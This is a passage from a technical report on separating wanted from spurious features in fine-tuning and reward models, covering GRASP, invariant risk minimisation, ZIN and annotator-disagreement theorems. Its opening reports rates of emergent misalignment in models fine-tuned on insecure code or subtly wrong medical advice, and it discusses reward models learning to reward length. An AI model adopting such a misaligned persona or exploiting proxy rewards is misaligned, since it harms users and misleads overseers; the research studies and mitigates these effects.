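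After ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code, a model with 32 billion parameters gave misaligned answers to 59.1% of general questions, or 4.0% if incoherent answers are left out. After GRASP, it gave no misaligned answers by either measure, but still wrote vulnerable code 92.3% of the time, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. A version that used labelled examples of misaligned answers to find the direction did worse, with 9.8% misaligned answers after two passes through the data.

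In a smaller model fine-tuned on subtly wrong medical advice, misaligned answers to general questions fell from 2.5% to 0.6% (about 20 to 5 answers out of 800). The model followed the style of the medical data as closely as before.

The political experiment fine-tuned a model on posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning. On a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), the model's answers on other political topics moved from 0.34 to 0.47 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.40 with GRASP. The quality of its financial advice fell from 1.69 out of 5 to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.99 with GRASP, so GRASP reduced the damage, but there was no improvement at the task for it to preserve.

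### When the surprising factor is the one the trainer wants

The proof of Theorem 1 uses the coherence and size of the spurious part, but not whether anyone considers it spurious. The following test, which is the author's own, examines what happens when that part is wanted. It is an argument, not an experiment.

Suppose a magazine wants a chatbot with a right-leaning voice and fine-tunes it on the same finance posts because they were the easiest to obtain. The posts, gradients and ΔW are the same as before, so GRASP finds the same directions and suppresses the voice the magazine wanted. The same problem would arise if a developer wanted a chatbot to admit uncertainty and trained it on cautious answers to questions about many subjects. The caution would be coherent, the subjects would be varied, and the caution might be surprising given the model's usual confident tone. If so, the theorems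 would guarantee that GRASP removed most of the caution and kept most of what the model learned about the subjects.

Even in the original experiment, which feature counts as spurious depends on what the researchers wanted. They treat writing insecure code as the task to preserve and the malicious persona as spurious, although most developers would want neither.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues address a related worry, that the factor may not be spurious in their sense. They cite an experiment in which the same insecure code, presented as teaching material, caused no emergent misalignment. Such code from a teacher is already likely under a pretrained model, so the surprise is small and the bound becomes vacuous, which they regard as the correct outcome. But the procedure can still remove something when the bound is vacuous, because every nonzero matrix has a strongest component. They suggest checking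 for a clear gap between the strongest component and the next, and the medical and political corrections have one. However, a gap only shows that one factor dominates, and that factor could still be wanted. Finally, they suggest inspecting the directions and making a "domain-informed judgment" about whether to remove them, which again depends on a person's intentions.

A small reward model shows what can go wrong without that judgement. Its only weights are on correctness and length, both start at zero, and annotators follow correctness alone. Ordinary training gives weights of 2 and 0, so the strongest direction in the correction is correctness. GRASP would block that direction and train again. If the more correct answer is longer in 80% of pairs, the new weights are 0 on correctness and 0.99 on length. This does not contradict Theorem 1, because a model with two weights has no complex task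 to spread over many directions. But it shows that the theorem's assumptions matter, and that a reward model's strongest direction may well be the quality people care about most.

### Assumptions built into reward models

Developers can also build an assumption into the reward model. They can divide its internal representation into a part that sets the reward and a part that doesn't, penalise the amount of information it keeps, or make it use few features. The author's own calculations below show the assumption behind each design in the running example.

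A developer might divide the representation into two parts, require them to be independent, and let only one of them predict the choice. As the earlier example with unlabelled answers showed, independence does not determine whether correctness or length should be one of the parts, but the prediction requirement does. With the probabilities from Lin and colleagues' counterexample, the longer answer wins 85% of the time and the more correct one 75%, so the part that sets the reward would contain length. The design works only if the wanted feature is the better predictor, which is the reverse of what EIIL needs.

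The information bottleneck penalizes the reward model for every bit of information it keeps about the answers, in the hope that it will drop whatever is irrelevant. Chen, Xiong and colleagues mention it as a possible supplement to invariance when genuine and spurious features share a hidden cause. The penalty helps if annotators ignore length, because length then adds no information about their choice beyond what correctness provides, and any penalty is enough to remove it.

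The outcome is different if length helps to predict the choice. With the same probabilities as before, length provides 0.39 bits of information about the choice, correctness 0.19, and both together 0.49. Keeping one feature takes 1 bit, and keeping both takes 1.91 bits because they overlap. Suppose the reward model must keep or drop each feature whole, and the penalty is β for each bit it keeps. When β is between 0.11 and 0.39, the best option is to keep length and drop correctness, even though the penalty was meant to remove the spurious feature.

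Sparsity is the assumption that people choose for few reasons. A common way to impose it is to penalise the sum of the absolute weights. In the earlier rotated example, annotators who follow correctness have the reward 2·z1, which can also be written as 1.41 times thoroughness plus 1.41 times concision (the negative of padding). The penalty is 2 for the correctness description and 2.83 for the other, so it favours the right one. Requiring non-negative weights would not have excluded the wrong description, because both of its weights are positive. But if annotators valued correctness and length equally, with weights of 1.41 each, the penalty would favour a wrong description that combines these two reasons into the single feature of thoroughness.

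The result also depends on units. Suppose correctness and length coincide in every pair. If both are recorded as +1 or −1, all non-negative weights that add up to 2 have the same penalty. If length is instead recorded as +2 or −2, a weight of 1 on length has the same effect as a weight of 2 on correctness, so the penalty selects length alone.

Each of these designs may be sensible for a particular dataset, but the examples show that none of them is sufficient as a general rule for separating wanted from unwanted features, even with unlimited data.

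### What success on a benchmark can show

The gains on Waterbirds and insecure code are real, and an assumption that holds on many datasets is valuable. But researchers usually know the spurious feature before they test a method, and in the standard examples it is one that networks learn easily and nobody wants the model to use, such as colour, background or texture. Good results on such data show that the method's assumption fits this pattern. They are little evidence that it will hold for preference data, where people may want the model to use an easy feature and ignore a subtle one, such as flattery.

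A stricter test would use mirrored datasets, which have the same pooled data but opposite roles for the two features. CMNIST and MCOLOR come close to this, and EIIL did well on CMNIST but badly on MCOLOR. A method that appeared to succeed on both datasets in an exactly mirrored pair would have to be getting information from outside the pooled data. The choice of settings is an obvious possible source, because validation data that has group labels or comes from a shifted distribution can reveal which feature to avoid.

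Mirrored datasets at least contain examples in which the two features disagree. When the features always coincide, methods that sort or reweight examples cannot help. If the longer answer is also the more thorough one in every pair, the same holds in every group and under every weighting, so length looks exactly as stable as thoroughness. GRASP would not need pairs in which the features disagree, but it would need the two features to affect the weights differently, and the choice of which one to treat as unwanted would still be a guess.

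Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2021), in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features*, call bias "a human-defined concept that can vary across tasks". On that view, an assumption about spurious features is partly a guess about what people want. In a mirrored pair, the only missing information is which of two features to distrust, and a single yes-or-no answer supplies it. Someone who knows that the easier feature is the unwanted one can use learning from failure with some confidence, but that knowledge has to come from a source other than the data.

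## What must environments or metadata satisfy to reveal spurious features?

A record of where each example came from can sometimes reveal which feature is spurious. This assumes that people's reasons for a choice stay the same across sources, or environments, while accidental correlations vary in strength. Both parts of the assumption can fail. Several theorems establish how many environments a method needs and how much they must differ.

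### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a training method, IRM. In the paper's example, 80% of cow pictures from one country show green pastures, compared with 90% from another. The background is therefore stronger evidence of a cow in one country than in the other, while the animal's shape is equally good evidence in both.

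IRM splits a model into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction. It chooses both to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), provided that w is the best possible classifier for Φ in every environment e

where Rᵉ is the average error in environment e. For the usual measures of error, the condition means that the expected label, given the extracted features, is the same in every environment.

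Two environments are enough to resolve the earlier two-feature counterexample, in which pooled data could not show whether X1 or X2 caused the label. If X1 is the cause, it matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while X2 matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. X1 therefore passes IRM's test and X2 fails it. Using both features together also fails, because the probability that Y = 1 given both features changes between environments. When both point to Y = 1, that probability is 92% in the first environment and 96% in the second. When only X1 does, it is 43% and 25%. If X2 is the cause, the same test selects X2.

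Arjovsky and colleagues warn that using two random subsets of a dataset as environments reveals nothing, because both follow the same distribution, while splitting by an arbitrary variable can make a genuine relation look unstable. They also point out that researchers routinely shuffle data from different sources together, which destroys the information needed to divide it into environments.

### When the answers come before the judgement

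The spurious feature in the counterexample is an effect of the label. This matters because, as *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) explains, any set of features that contains all the direct causes of the label and none of its effects is stable. The direct causes are therefore only the smallest stable set, and even that holds only under further conditions on the environments.

Annotators choose between answers that are already written, so their choice cannot affect any feature of an answer. Suppose they ignore length, and the dataset records both correctness and length. The relation between correctness and preference is then stable across sources, and it remains stable when length is added, so stability alone cannot exclude length. Length can be excluded because it adds nothing to the prediction once correctness is known, and preference labels can show this without any environments.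 *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) avoids the difficulty by assuming that adding a spurious feature always makes the relation differ between environments, which is not true here.

Environments are more useful when a relevant feature was not recorded, as a calculation made for this report illustrates. In the earlier example, annotators give correctness a weight of 1.10 and either length or thoroughness a weight of 1.73. Nobody recorded thoroughness, and the more thorough answer is always the longer one. Suppose we add a second source with more padding, where the longer answer is the more thorough one in only 70% of pairs, regardless of which is more correct. The table shows how often the more correct answer wins.

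| Pair | First source, under either account | Second source, if annotators react to length | Second source, if they react to thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More correct answer is longer | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.765 |
| More correct answer is shorter | 0.346 | 0.346 | 0.526 |

The two accounts now predict different data, even though nobody has measured thoroughness. A change between sources would suggest that length was at least partly a proxy for something else.

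But the annotators in the second source might have different tastes. If they do react to length, with weights of 0.64 on correctness and 0.54 on length, the win rates are again 0.765 and 0.526. The environment labels help only if we can assume that people judge the same way in both sources.

### Learning the environments from metadata

Often nobody has divided the data into environments, but each example has some metadata, such as a date or a location. Lin and colleagues, who devised the counterexample, also propose a method called ZIN that learns a division from metadata. A function ρ looks only at an example's metadata Z and assigns the example to one of K environments, or partly to several. The method then works with the expression

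R(w, Φ) + λ·Σₖ [Rₖ(w, Φ) − Rₖ(wₖ, Φ)]

Here R is the error on all the data, Rₖ is the error in environment k, wₖ is a classifier fitted to that environment alone, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The bracket measures how much the error in environment k would fall if it had its own classifier. Training chooses ρ to maximize the total reduction, and Φ and w to minimize the whole expression. It therefore finds the division of the data under which the current features look least stable, and drops features that look unstable under that division.

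Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN identifies the genuine features under two main conditions. They use the conditional entropy H(Y | X), the average uncertainty about the label that remains once X is known. Let Xv be the genuine features and Xs any single spurious feature.

- No added information: H(Y | Xv, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | Xv) for every ρ. Once the genuine features are known, the metadata say nothing more about the label.
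- Exposure: for every Xs there is some ρ with H(Y | Xs) − H(Y | Xs, ρ(Z)) ≥ C, where C is greater than zero. Some division of the data by metadata changes the relation between each spurious feature and the label.

In the counterexample with X1 as the cause, suppose the metadata record which environment each example came from. X1 leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the label whether or not the environment is known. X2 leaves 0.610 bits, which falls to 0.595 when the environment is known. The conditions therefore hold, but the only sign that X2 is spurious is a difference of about 0.014 bits.

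The theorem also assumes that every feature contains information about the label that the others do not, and that adding a second feature never reduces a spurious feature's penalty to zero. Both assumptions fail when annotators ignore length and the dataset records correctness, because length then adds no information about the label and looks stable when combined with correctness. Lin and colleagues suggest first using ordinary variable selection to remove uninformative features.

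### Why ZIN needs both conditions

If the metadata add information about the label, some division makes the genuine features look unstable. Since ρ searches for such divisions, ZIN penalises those features and drops at least some of them. If a spurious feature looks stable under every division, as a bias with the same strength in every source would, ZIN keeps it because it incurs no penalty and improves the predictions. These proofs concern ZIN, and a method with other information might not need the same conditions.

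Lin and colleagues' Corollary 1 shows why ZIN cannot replace metadata with a division computed from the data. Suppose ρ can see the labels and puts every example with Y = 1 in one group and every example with Y = 0 in the other. The group then determines the label, so knowing it reduces the uncertainty about the label left by the genuine feature from 0.811 bits to zero. This drop is far larger than the 0.014 bits that exposed the spurious feature, so the genuine feature receives a large penalty.

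The same argument applies to divisions computed from both features and labels, and to methods such as EIIL that give every example its own free weight. EIIL sometimes succeeds because its reference model happens to produce a division that leaves the genuine feature stable.

Lin and colleagues violate each condition in turn in a simulation. Examples have positions on a square map, and a genuine feature predicts the label 80% of the time. The spurious feature matches the label 99.9% of the time in one half of the map and 80% in the other. The table shows ZIN's lowest accuracy across four test sets in which the correlation between the spurious feature and the label is weaker, reversed or unchanged.

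| Input to ρ | Condition broken | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both map coordinates | neither | 77.3% |
| Only the coordinate along which the correlation changes | neither | 77.2% |
| Only the other coordinate | exposure | 16.8% |
| The features | no added information | 26.0% |
| The features and the label | no added information | 58.9% |

Using the features alone fails here because the spurious feature is an effect of the label and so carries extra information about it. Preference data avoid this problem if annotators judge only the text and Xv includes everything in it that they react to, because no other property of the text then adds information about their choice beyond what Xv provides.

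### How well metadata work on real data

Lin and colleagues also tested ZIN on CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. The task was to recognise whether a person was smiling, and they selected the training pictures so that most women were smiling and most men were not. They withheld gender from ZIN but provided up to seven other attributes: young, blond hair, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, big nose, bags under the eyes, and chubby.

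Without metadata, ordinary training had a worst-case accuracy of 47.58%. ZIN reached 47.62% with one attribute, 63.47% with four and 67.27% with all seven. IRM, which received environments based on gender, reached 75.03%.

The improvement is large, but some of the chosen attributes, such as blond hair, are much more common in one gender in this dataset, which helps expose gender as a spurious feature. High cheekbones are a questionable choice because smiling raises the cheeks, so this attribute may add information about the label. The experiment shows that ZIN can work without a record of the spurious feature, but someone still had to choose suitable metadata.

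The choice of metadata affected accuracy in a test on satellite data, where the task was to identify types of land cover in Africa after training on data from elsewhere. Ordinary training scored 58.3%, while ZIN scored 66.1% using location and 62.5% using climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score to climate itself helping to predict land cover, which breaks the first condition. EIIL, which used no metadata but had an inductive bias that happened to suit the task, scored 64.8%, higher than ZIN with climate.

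### How many environments are enough?

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) derives the exact number of environments IRM needs in a simple model. The model generates the label first, then genuine and spurious features that vary around averages that depend on the label. Only the spurious features' averages and spread differ between environments. When the observed data are a linear mixture of all the features, IRM's best solution uses only the genuine ones if and only if there are more environments than spurious features.

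Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and there are two spurious features, length and formatting. In source A, length averages 1·y and formatting averages 2·y. In source B, length averages 2·y and formatting averages 1·y. Each feature has a variance of 1 in both sources. Neither feature is stable on its own, but their sum averages 3·y with a variance of 2 in both sources, so the best classifier for the sum is the same in both. IRM keeps the sum because it is stable and improves the predictions. A third source where both features average 1·y would reveal that the sum is spurious, because the sum would average 2·y there, and no other combination of the two features would be stable across all three sources.

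*SplitJEPA* (2026) gives the practical example of a robot whose camera angle and lighting always change together in a fixed proportion. Some combination of the two then stays constant and cannot be distinguished from genuine content. Rosenfeld and colleagues' exact threshold does not directly apply to preference data, because it depends on spurious features being effects of the label. But the same kind of coincidence can occur in preference data when sources with longer answers also have less formatting.

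The problem is harder when the data are a nonlinear function of the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only genuine features on inputs close to those seen in training and uses every feature elsewhere. With 100 spurious features and suitable settings, it differs from the ideal model on at most about four training examples in a million. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves almost exactly like a model from ordinary training. To exclude such models, the training environments would have to cover most of the possible ones, and then ordinary training might work just as well.

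*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives a more encouraging result for the two-feature problem, showing that any two distinct environments are enough for IRM in its exact form. This agrees with the linear threshold, since there is only one spurious feature. For any data with finitely many possible inputs, almost any two environments are enough if the probabilities vary very regularly with the environment's settings (as analytic functions). Accidental stability is rare here because finitely many inputs allow only finitely many groupings, whereas continuous features allow endless fine-tuning. If the dependence is merely continuous, even infinitely many environments may be too few, because the relation can change direction outside the range they cover.

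Kamath and colleagues also show that the practical version of IRM can fail where the exact one succeeds. Checking every classifier is too hard, so the practical version only checks whether multiplying all the model's outputs by a constant would reduce the error in any environment. Suppose the genuine feature matches the label 90% of the time, and the spurious one matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other. With labels of +1 and −1, the practical version predicts 0.96 when both features point to +1 and 0.29 when only the genuine one does. In both environments, the first prediction is too high and the second is too low, but the errors cancel, so the model passes the check.

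This model relies on the spurious feature even more than an ordinarily trained model does. When the spurious correlation reverses, its error is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for exact IRM. Adding more environments where the spurious feature matches the label more than 72% of the time does not help.

*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives two-feature examples in which two environments leave two candidate sets of stable features, and adding a third leaves only one. So even in very small problems, two environments are only sometimes enough.

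### How different must the environments be?

With limited data, no relation looks exactly the same in every environment. Kamath and colleagues simulated this by shifting the match rates in three environments by up to half a percentage point. When they required their check to hold exactly, the only model that passed ignored its input. Real methods must therefore tolerate small differences, which makes weak spurious variation hard to detect.

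Zhou and colleagues work out how the amount of data needed depends on the diversity of the environments. They consider d features in total, of which k are genuine, and let μₑ be the vector of strengths with which the d − k spurious features follow the label in environment e. They then combine the differences between environments in a matrix:

F = Σ (μₑ − μₑ′)(μₑ − μₑ′)ᵀ, summed over all pairs of environments

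If F has rank d − k, every spurious direction changes between some pair of environments, and the genuine features are identifiable except in rare cases where effects cancel exactly. In the example with length and formatting, μ is (1, 2) in source A and (2, 1) in source B. They differ by (−1, 1), so F has rank 1 and the sum of the two features goes undetected. Adding a third source with μ = (1, 1) raises the rank to 2.

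This condition requires at least d − k + 1 environments, consistent with Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because fewer environments may be enough if the spurious features vary in a simple, structured way.

Let γ measure how much the most variable spurious feature changes between environments. If the other spurious directions vary on a similar scale, the critical number of examples per environment is

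n* = C₀·k(d − k)/(|E|·γ²)

where |E| is the number of environments and C₀ depends on the noise and on how evenly the variation is spread. Well below n*, no method can reliably recover the genuine features. Halving the diversity quadruples the data required, and at γ = 0 no amount of data is enough.

In simulations with 20 features, of which 4 were genuine, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of genuine features among those selected from 20% (the same as random selection) to 100%. Raising the sample size from 200 to 2,000 increased that share from 70% to 100%. The simulations used four environments by default, while the rank condition would require 17.

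Zhou and colleagues' results on real images are harder to interpret. On Waterbirds, the bird photographs with land or water backgrounds, IRM's worst-group accuracy was 74% with "low diversity" and 86% with "high diversity". But the high-diversity data also had a much weaker link between bird and background. This probably explains most of IRM's gain, because ordinary training, which doesn't use environments, improved even more, from 68% to 84%.

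### When the data suffice but the computation does not

Even if the data determine the genuine features, finding them may take too long. Zhou and colleagues build a family of datasets in which the label depends on one hidden combination of a few features out of many. An exhaustive search finds this combination using a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the number of combinations to search grows very quickly. There are 4,845 ways to choose 4 features from 20, and about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 from 1,000.

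Zhou and colleagues prove that any fast (polynomial-time) algorithm that came close to the right combination could also find a sparse predictive pattern in noisy data, a problem they assume to be hard. This holds even with only two environments. Their assumption resembles well-known conjectures, such as the conjecture that it is hard to find a planted clique (a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network), but they do not derive it from them. They also note that some simpler versions of the problem are easy.

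The spurious feature in this construction is a single extra column whose link to the label visibly changes between environments. The hard part is finding the genuine combination, which would be just as hard without the spurious feature. The theorem therefore matters most when nobody knows what a good answer consists of. It gives little reason to expect trouble in checking an easily measured feature such as length. Zhou and colleagues also list several conditions under which fast methods work, including a clear gap between stable and unstable features.

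### Metadata in preference datasets

Preference datasets may record metadata such as the source of each prompt, the date of each judgement and the model that wrote each answer. Lin and colleagues' rule of thumb is that metadata should be related to the features but should neither affect the label directly nor be affected by it. The applications of this rule below are this report's own.

Prompt source is a natural candidate because the link between length and thoroughness probably depends on the question. A long answer may contain necessary steps if the question is about programming, but may be mostly padding if it is trivia. If the link were equally strong in every source, the exposure condition would fail.

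The condition of no added information fails if each source had its own annotators or instructions, or if people apply different standards to different prompts. Suppose one source contains factual questions, where correctness has a weight of 2, and the other contains creative writing, where it has a weight of 0.5. The more correct answer then wins 88% of the time in the first source and 62% in the second, so ZIN might reject correctness as unstable. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes the general problem that requiring stability across more domains can discard information useful in only some of them. Comparing sources only within one type of prompt would help, but it would leave fewer environments.

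The date of a judgement can reveal a spurious feature if newer chatbots pad their answers more, or less, than older ones, but it reveals little if the developers collected everything within a few weeks from the same chatbots. The date also helps predict the choice itself if the instructions, the pool of annotators or people's tastes changed during collection. Suppose annotators start with weights of 2 on correctness and 1 on length, then ignore length after the instructions change. If the more correct answer is longer in 80% of pairs throughout, annotators choose it 91% of the time before the change and 88% after it. Correctness on its own then looks unstable too, although its weight never changed.

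The identity of the model that wrote each answer is probably the best of the three for exposing length, since some models pad their answers much more than others. If annotators cannot see which model they are judging, its identity can affect their choice only through the text. But the identity still adds information if the record of the genuine features is incomplete or wrong. In the earlier example, the record of which answer is more correct was wrong 10% of the time, and length helped predict where the errors were. If the stronger model usually writes the more correct answer, its identity helps in the same way.

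Grouping pairs by which two models they compare, without regard to which model wrote which answer, avoids this problem. With the numbers from that example, the answer recorded as more correct wins 80% of the time in every group, however unequal the models, as long as the record's error rate is the same throughout. A model's leaderboard position would be worse metadata if the ranking comes from the same votes, because the labels then partly determine it.

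Combining several kinds of metadata gives more groups and usually more variation, but each kind must also meet the condition of no added information. That condition is hardest to meet for annotator identity, because people differ in what they value. The number of groups also limits what the rank condition can guarantee. Ten sources can expose at most nine independent spurious directions, but answers may differ in many more ways.

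## Can disagreement between annotators take the place of environments?

Annotator identities are poor metadata for a method like ZIN because annotators value different things, but another approach uses these differences as evidence. If all annotators favour correct answers but only some favour long ones, correctness is the better candidate for what the labels were meant to measure.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, by Ng and colleagues, proves a theorem based on this idea for the case where nobody has named the spurious features. Under its assumptions, the data determine which factors all annotators share. Whether the shared factors are the genuine ones depends on two further conditions, which nobody can check from the data.

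### What the theorem assumes

Suppose each text has n hidden factors, written as a vector Z, and annotator k gives the text the reward

Rₖ = Wₖ·Z + noise

where Wₖ is that annotator's list of weights. An annotator "uses" a factor if its weight isn't zero. The factors may be correlated with one another, and the text may contain other information that affects nobody's reward. Theorem 2 of Ng and colleagues guarantees that the shared factors are identifiable under five assumptions:

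- Linear rewards: each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of factors, as above.
- Well-behaved noise: the distribution of an annotator's ratings of a text determines the weighted sum behind them. Normally distributed noise is fine.
- Varied answers: the factors vary in n independent directions. If length and thoroughness had equal values in every answer, this would fail, so disagreement can't fill gaps in the data.
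- Varied annotators: there are n annotators whose lists of weights are linearly independent.
- No coincidences: among annotators who use the same factors, the weights vary so freely that any fixed combination of them has zero probability of cancelling out.

The guarantee covers the shared factors as a group. If the annotators share two factors, correctness and clarity, the method may return their sum and difference instead, which contain the same information.

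The last assumption is the most demanding. Suppose some annotators follow correctness alone, while the others all give correctness a weight of 2 and length a weight of 1. Correctness is the shared factor. But a learner could treat "2 × correctness + length" as a single factor, so that the first group uses only correctness, the second uses only the new factor, and the two groups appear to share nothing. This description fits the ratings perfectly and uses fewer weights than the true one. If the weights vary continuously from person to person, combining factors this way reduces the number of weights for only a negligible share of annotators.

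Strictly, then, the theorem needs infinitely many annotators. Ng and colleagues adapt it from a result in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) about learning many prediction tasks at once, treating each annotator as a task. The original result likewise needs infinitely many tasks. With a finite panel, a learner can still choose a factor that hides correctness in one person's weights, which is enough to remove correctness from the set that everyone shares.

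### How the proof works

The proof compares the true factors with those a learner finds by fitting everyone's ratings:

1. The learner looks for the best fit under two limits. No annotator may use more learned factors than true ones, and the number of learned factors that everyone shares may not exceed the true number. The true description satisfies both limits and fits perfectly, so the learner's best solution must fit perfectly too.
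2. Because answers and annotators are varied enough, two perfect fits can differ only by a linear mixture: Z = LẐ, where Ẑ is the vector of learned factors and L is an invertible matrix. The learned weights are then WₖL.
3. Since L is invertible, one can pair each true factor with a different learned factor that appears in its mixture. Someone who uses three true factors gives some weight to all three of their partners, because nothing cancels by coincidence. The limit allows only three, so that person gives every other learned factor a weight of zero.
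4. For the same reason, none of those other learned factors can appear in the true factors this person uses. A factor that everyone uses is therefore a mixture of the partners of shared factors only. Everyone also uses those partners, and the limit on shared factors leaves no room for any others.

In Ng and colleagues' example, one annotator uses factors 1 to 4 and another uses factors 3 to 5. The first ignores factor 5, which shows that factor 5's partner doesn't appear in factors 1 to 4. The second ignores factors 1 and 2, which shows that their partners don't appear in factors 3 to 5. Factors 3 and 4 are therefore mixtures of only their own two partners, so the learner recovers them as a pair. It can't separate them, because neither annotator uses one without the other.

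Lachapelle and colleagues separate every factor, but they also require that, for each factor, the tasks that ignore it together use all the others. The example doesn't meet this condition because no annotator ignores factor 3. Ng and colleagues don't need the condition because they recover only the shared group.

The example makes the most sense with two groups of annotators, because five factors require five independent lists of weights and two people can't supply that many. The limits in step 1 are another obstacle, because they depend on how many factors each person uses and how many everyone shares, and nobody would know those numbers in practice.

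For their own theorem, Lachapelle and colleagues replace the limit on each task's factors with a penalty on the weights. In tests on computer-generated images, where each label was a weighted sum of a few factors plus noise, this recovered the factors well at some penalty strengths, even when the factors were strongly correlated. But they point out that the fit to held-out data can't be used to choose the strength. Ng and colleagues don't report a test of Theorem 2, because their experiments cover only the case where a known surrogate, such as recorded length, is used in place of the spurious factors.

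### When is a shared factor genuine?

Corollary 1 of Ng and colleagues adds two conditions:

- Every annotator uses every genuine factor.
- No spurious factor is used by every annotator.

The first condition implies that the shared factors include all the genuine ones, and the second implies that they include nothing else, which completes the proof. The table shows what happens when each condition fails, for a commissioner who wants correctness and clarity but not length or formatting.

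| Case | Some annotators use | The others use | Shared factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | correctness, clarity, length | correctness, clarity, formatting | correctness, clarity |
| Everyone favours length | correctness, clarity, length | correctness, clarity, length, formatting | correctness, clarity, length |
| Some ignore correctness | correctness, clarity, length | clarity, formatting | clarity |

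If every annotator favours length, Theorem 2 still holds, but the recovered factors include length, and a reward model trained on them can learn to reward it. Deleting one output would not be enough to remove length afterwards, because the method may return the three factors mixed together. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor everyone uses would be indistinguishable from a genuine one. Many other remedies also fail when a bias is this widespread.

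The method requires annotators who ignore length completely. Large differences in how much annotators like length don't help, because someone who gives it a weight of 0.1 still shares the preference with someone who gives it a weight of 3. Annotators who ignore length are also hard to recognise. An annotator with a weight of 0.1 picks the longer of two otherwise equal answers 52.5% of the time, and would have to judge about 1,600 such pairs before the difference from 50% reached two standard errors.

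The opposite failure occurs when some annotators ignore a genuine quality. For example, they may be unable to tell whether code works, so they judge it by its clarity and formatting. Correctness is then missing from the shared set, and a reward model trained on what remains can't distinguish correct code from incorrect code that is equally clear and well formatted.

Recruiting more annotators makes it less likely that length is kept, but more likely that correctness is removed. Suppose each annotator independently has a 10% chance of ignoring length and a 1% chance of ignoring correctness. With 23 annotators, the chance that somebody ignores length and nobody ignores correctness is 72%, the highest for any panel size. With 200 annotators it is 13%, because somebody will probably ignore correctness. Since the theorem assumes an unlimited supply of annotators, correctness would be removed even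 if only a tiny proportion of them ignored it.

Fixing this by keeping only the factors that nearly everyone uses requires someone to choose a threshold. At 95%, a length bias found in 96% of people would count as genuine, and a quality that only 90% of people can judge would count as spurious. The threshold then seems to me a poor substitute for a statement of intent, since how common a preference is doesn't show whether the commissioner wants it.

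### Does the theorem need ratings, or are comparisons enough?

As stated, Theorem 2 requires a numerical reward from each annotator for each text. Ng and colleagues use comparisons only later, when they train a reward model on the recovered factors. This leaves a gap between the theorem and typical preference data, which they describe as pairs of preferred and rejected texts.

The gap can probably be closed. Lachapelle and colleagues allow categorical labels, provided that the label's distribution determines the weighted sum behind it. Choices that follow the Bradley–Terry formula meet this requirement, because their probabilities determine differences in reward. One could therefore replace each text in the proof with a pair of texts, and the text's factors with the difference between the pair's factors. These differences would then have to vary in n independent directions.

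The pairwise version would also leave open whether the same amount had been added to the factors of all answers to a prompt, which is as harmless as adding a constant to all their rewards. But Ng and colleagues don't prove this version, and it would depend on people's choices following the assumed formula exactly.

### When nobody records who made each choice

Even the pairwise version would require knowing which choices came from the same person. Suppose all annotators give correctness and length a weight of 1 each. They pick the more correct answer 88% of the time when it is longer and 50% when it is shorter. Now suppose half the annotators follow only correctness and half follow only length, each with a weight of 2. When the more correct answer is longer, both halves pick it 88% of the time. When it is shorter, the correctness half picks it 88% of the time and the length half 12%, which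 averages 50%. The pooled choices are the same for both populations, even though all annotators use both features in the first and no feature is common to all annotators in the second.

More varied pairs, in which answers differ by larger or unequal amounts, would distinguish these two populations. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that no variety of pairs is enough in general. Suppose half the annotators have some list of weights β and the other half have the exact opposite, −β. The probability of choosing one answer over another is then

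½σ(β·d) + ½σ(−β·d) = ½

where d is the difference between the answers' features, because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). Every pair splits evenly, whatever β is. A population divided over length therefore gives the same data as one divided over formatting, or one in which nobody cares about anything. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) uses a similar symmetry to construct a mixture of user types whose pairwise choices match those of indifferent people.

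Asking people to choose from three answers breaks the symmetry. Suppose three equally correct answers have length scores of 1, 0 and −1, and half the annotators give length a weight of 2 while the other half give it a weight of −2. An annotator's chance of choosing an answer is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to three options. The longest and shortest answers are then each chosen 44% of the time, and the middle one only 12%. If everyone were indifferent to length, each would be chosen a third of the time.

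Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem from econometrics that generalizes this. With three or more options, the whole distribution of weights in the population is identifiable, even if each person makes only one choice and doesn't rank the losing answers. The theorem assumes that rewards are linear in known features, that those features vary freely around zero, and that extreme weights are not too common. It also assumes that the answers people see are unrelated to what they value, which fails in the earlier example of medical experts and jargon. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) similarly finds that correlations between preferences can be identified from choices of the best of three, but not from pairs.

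The practical gain is less clear. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated annotators with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and let each annotator make one choice. Their method sorts annotators into hidden types and trains a language model for each type.

| Data | Opposite personalities | Third personality |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between two | 51.5% and 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Choices among three | 58.4% and 58.4% | 63.4% |
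| Models trained with the true types known | 76.0% and 77.3% | 71.0% |

The figures are accuracies in predicting each type's preferences. A third option improved accuracy for the opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but it remained far below what was possible when the types were known.

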